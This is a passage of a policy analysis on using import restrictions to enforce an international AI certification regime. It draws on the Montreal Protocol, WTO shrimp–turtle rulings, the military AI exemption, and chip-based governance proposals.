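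Trade restrictions were only one reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Developing countries also received ten extra years to comply, technical help and money. India and China, which together had nearly 40 per cent of the world's population, made clear that they would not join without adequate funding. Richer members created a fund, with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million to cover India and China. By 1997 they had agreed to contribute about $1.3 billion through 1999. The OECD concluded that the fund brought in the largest developing countries, and that the shrinking market outside the treaty then gave nearly everyone else a reason to join.

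By 1993, world production and consumption of CFCs and halons, another group of ozone-depleting chemicals, had fallen by about 60 per cent. The Protocol had 163 members by 1997, and researchers had documented very few cases of companies moving production to escape it. This is the best evidence that trade restrictions can support a global safety rule. But the Protocol's success depended on conditions that AI lacks. Companies found substitutes faster and more cheaply than they had predicted, and DuPont, the main American producer, said in 1986 that it could sell alternatives within about five years with the right incentives.

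### Whether customs officers could recognise AI

The Protocol's members also found a limit to what customs officers can check. They considered three categories of trade, each of which has an equivalent in AI:

| Trade under the Protocol | AI equivalent | Could officials identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chemicals themselves | A model that customers use online or download | Not at a border, though a government could block a known service |
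| Products containing them, such as refrigerators | A robot or car that runs a model | Often, from its documents or technical tests |
| Products made with them, such as circuit boards | A medicine or shirt that a company designed with a model's help | Almost never |

Technical experts found in 1993 that some residues in products made with CFCs would be very expensive to detect and others would be undetectable. The members accepted this and concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was "not feasible". They never banned the circuit boards that had been one of Korea's concerns.

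The AI proposal goes beyond what they thought possible. Trager and colleagues propose that members require any AI used to develop an imported product to come from a certified country. A chemical solvent at least touches the product, but a chatbot that helped an engineer choose the shape of a car door leaves nothing to detect. So many companies now use AI in design, programming and office work that a literal ban could apply to almost any manufactured good.

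Paperwork could replace some of the investigation. Under a certification system in the timber trade, each company that handles certified wood must hold a certificate, so a buyer can trace a table back to a forest. Importers could similarly declare which models they had used and where developers had trained them. Trager and colleagues mention techniques for marking digital files to show their origin. But a developer can copy a model's weights, retrain it slightly and rename it. False paperwork was a problem even for CFCs, which smugglers could pass off as recycled. Illegal trade in CFCs reached an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year.

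Online services would be even harder for customs officers to control because nothing passes through a port. Regulators would have to act against the seller, the payment company or the business customer. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products and expect that export control systems would have to evolve.

A narrower ban could still work. The Protocol's members listed only six categories of product containing CFCs. An AI agreement could likewise cover only online access to frontier models and devices that run them. Few companies develop such models, so regulators could keep a list of approved models. However, this ban would exclude most of the goods in the original proposal, which would remove much of the pressure on uncertified countries.

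### The shrimp–turtle case

An import ban based on another country's AI laws would conflict with most-favoured-nation treatment and with the WTO's general ban on import restrictions other than duties and taxes, so the importing country would need an exception.

The closest precedent is a trade dispute over protecting sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. A 1989 American law banned shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO in 1996. In *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body accepted that a government may, in principle, make imports depend on another country's conservation policy. It found that the law fell within a general exception in Article XX of GATT for conserving exhaustible natural resources.

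The United States lost because of how it applied the law. The opening words of Article XX forbid "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail. The judges objected that the United States:

- required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own;
- rejected shrimp that fishers had caught with turtle-safe nets if their country had no certificate;
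- negotiated seriously with some countries but not with those that complained;
- gave applicants no formal hearing or written reasons when it refused them.

The United States kept the ban but began accepting programmes comparable in effectiveness, and it offered to negotiate a regional agreement. Malaysia challenged the revised system and lost its appeal on 22 October 2001 (Pruzin, 2001).

An IAIO could meet most of these conditions. Its standards would let governments choose their own methods, and it could hear applicants and explain its decisions. The objection about turtle-safe shrimp is harder to answer, because the IAIO would certify countries, not models. If a developer in an uncertified country passed every safety test, a ban on its model would resemble the ban on shrimp caught in turtle-safe nets. Certifying such developers separately would make the ban easier to defend but would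 weaken the pressure on their governments.

AI rules would probably rely on a different part of Article XX, which covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". This is a stricter standard than the one for conservation measures, which only have to relate to their aim. A panel would consider how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far the ban restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think that import controls would probably pass if they reduced the risks effectively. This is persuasive for a ban on access to a dangerous model, but much less so for a ban on shirts whose designer used a chatbot, because keeping out the shirts doesn't protect anyone from the chatbot.

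They also argue that IAIO standards could count as international standards under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which would make rules based on them easier to defend. A small founding group might not qualify, because in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels the Appellate Body held that a standard-setting body must be open to all WTO members. It rejected a body that countries could join only by invitation. The IAIO would therefore have to let any WTO member apply, even if it began with only a few members.

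The security exception offers another defence, though a weaker one for civilian products. Much also remains unsettled about how WTO rules apply to AI. *Navigating the AI Frontier* notes that members already discuss one another's AI regulations in the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade, which could help them settle some objections before anyone files a complaint.

By 1997, no member had challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions at the WTO. The OECD attributes this partly to politics, because few governments wanted to attack a treaty that almost every country had joined. An AI organisation that excluded the United States or China could not expect the same restraint.

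### Whether the ban could move the United States or China

Korea gave in partly because it needed American and European customers. American AI developers also want foreign customers, and a joint ban by the EU, Japan, India and Canada could cost them a great deal. They might then lobby Washington for rules that would earn a certificate. Some American companies similarly supported the Montreal Protocol because they wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits.

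But the ban would harm the countries that imposed it. Most of the leading models are American, so European and Japanese companies would lose tools that their competitors still had. Unlike members of the Montreal Protocol, who could switch to other chemicals, members of an IAIO without the United States might have to switch to weaker models.

The United States could also retaliate. American pressure led Canada to drop its digital services tax, and a ban on American AI would be a much larger provocation. Countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, which have signed agreements not to discriminate against American digital services, could lose tariff relief if they joined an IAIO without the United States.

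China would be hard to persuade for other reasons. It has a large home market, and American export controls already deny it many advanced chips, so a threat to withhold chips would add little. During the ozone negotiations, it refused to join until richer countries offered money. An equivalent offer today might be access to chips or advanced models, which the United States has spent years trying to prevent. If the United States joined and China did not, China could also set up a rival organisation and certify its own partners.

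Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers disagree more about AI regulation than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. This disagreement also makes the ozone precedent less encouraging for AI. The United States used about a third of the world's CFCs, but it had banned them in most aerosols in 1978 and later proposed international controls. The trade restrictions helped it and its partners bring in reluctant countries, but did not have to force the largest user to accept a rule it opposed.

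Import restrictions may be better at keeping the United States and China in an agreement than at getting them to join. If both joined, a later American president who wanted to abandon the safety rules would have to weigh the loss of foreign sales. That would be a stronger restraint than a treaty without penalties, though if either country left, it could start the cascade that Trager and colleagues fear.

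### Military AI

The plan excludes AI that governments build under their direct authority for the military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues do not regard this AI as safer. They write that competition between armies can be fiercer than between companies, and that countries behind the frontier may have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. They want governments to pursue limits on military AI in parallel, but expect slow progress.

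They put civilian AI first because companies were building most of the advanced models. American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. They also expect civilian rules to influence armies, which buy much of their technology from civilian suppliers and might adopt the same safety standards and monitoring methods.

The exclusion leaves a large loophole. A government could avoid the rules by moving a dangerous project from a company to its defence ministry, where the IAIO would have no authority. A licensed company could also sell a civilian model to an army, which might then remove the model's safeguards. A registry of advanced chips, which Trager and colleagues suggest, could at least show other governments how much computing power had moved out of civilian control.

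### Proposals and practice since 2023

The idea of an international AI organisation is older than this plan. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed one with the same name, which would start as a forum for debating policy and take on more regulatory work as its support grew. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by a group including Trager and several of the same co-authors, discussed FATF, ICAO and the IMO as models for monitoring how governments regulate. It noted that countries with inadequate AI governance might one day lose access to powerful AI.

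Later proposals have relied more on restricting access to chips than on restricting imports of goods that contain AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips. This avoids the problem of recognising AI inside finished goods, because customs officers can count chips. But like existing export controls, it would do little to restrain the countries that supply the chips.

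*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares what mechanisms built into chips could do for a national regulator with what an international treaty would require of them. If chips could reliably record large training runs, the IAIO would depend less on what national regulators told it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that rising international conflict makes ambitious coordination unlikely, and that the United States should now concentrate on governance at home. It predicts that private governance bodies will work across borders more easily than governments can. These bodies could certify developers abroad, but they could not order customs officers to turn away products from developers that refused certification.

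No government appears to have made imports depend on whether the exporting country's AI regulation has been certified. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because foreign developers must follow it if they sell AI systems in the EU, and in some cases if only the system's output is used there. But its requirements apply to the system and its developer, so a company can comply even if its home country has no AI law. The United States has not offered to lift its chip export controls for countries that meet an international safety standard.

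### Rules made elsewhere

In the AI articles and source-code clauses, trade negotiators write the AI rule, and a trade panel would judge any breach. Under the IAIO plan, AI specialists would write the rule, auditors would check whether governments enforced it, and trade would be used only for the penalty, which is restricted market access. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) describes the same arrangement in treaties on endangered species, hazardous waste and ozone. The treaties' trade restrictions encourage countries to join and keep non-members from benefiting without doing their share.

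Separating the rule from the penalty removes some weaknesses of trade agreements. Auditors could find a careless regulator before a model caused harm, and nobody would have to prove lost exports. The penalty could also be much larger than the usual suspension of equivalent benefits. Over several years, losing access to most foreign AI markets could cost a leading AI country more than the $44 billion needed for deterrence in the hypothetical case of the untested model. But members might hesitate to withdraw a certificate if that would badly hurt their own companies, and no import ban could recover a model that had already escaped.

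Trade agreements would still have a supporting role. Article 1.3 of the USMCA lists several environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol. A member may take measures to meet its obligations under these treaties even if the measures conflict with the USMCA, as long as their main purpose is not to impose a disguised restriction on trade. Governments could add an AI treaty to such a list, so that a country that barred uncertified AI would not have to defend itself before a trade panel. However, this protection covers only treaty obligations. Harack counts it as an advantage that governments could set up the IAIO without a treaty, but its members would then have no such obligations to cite.
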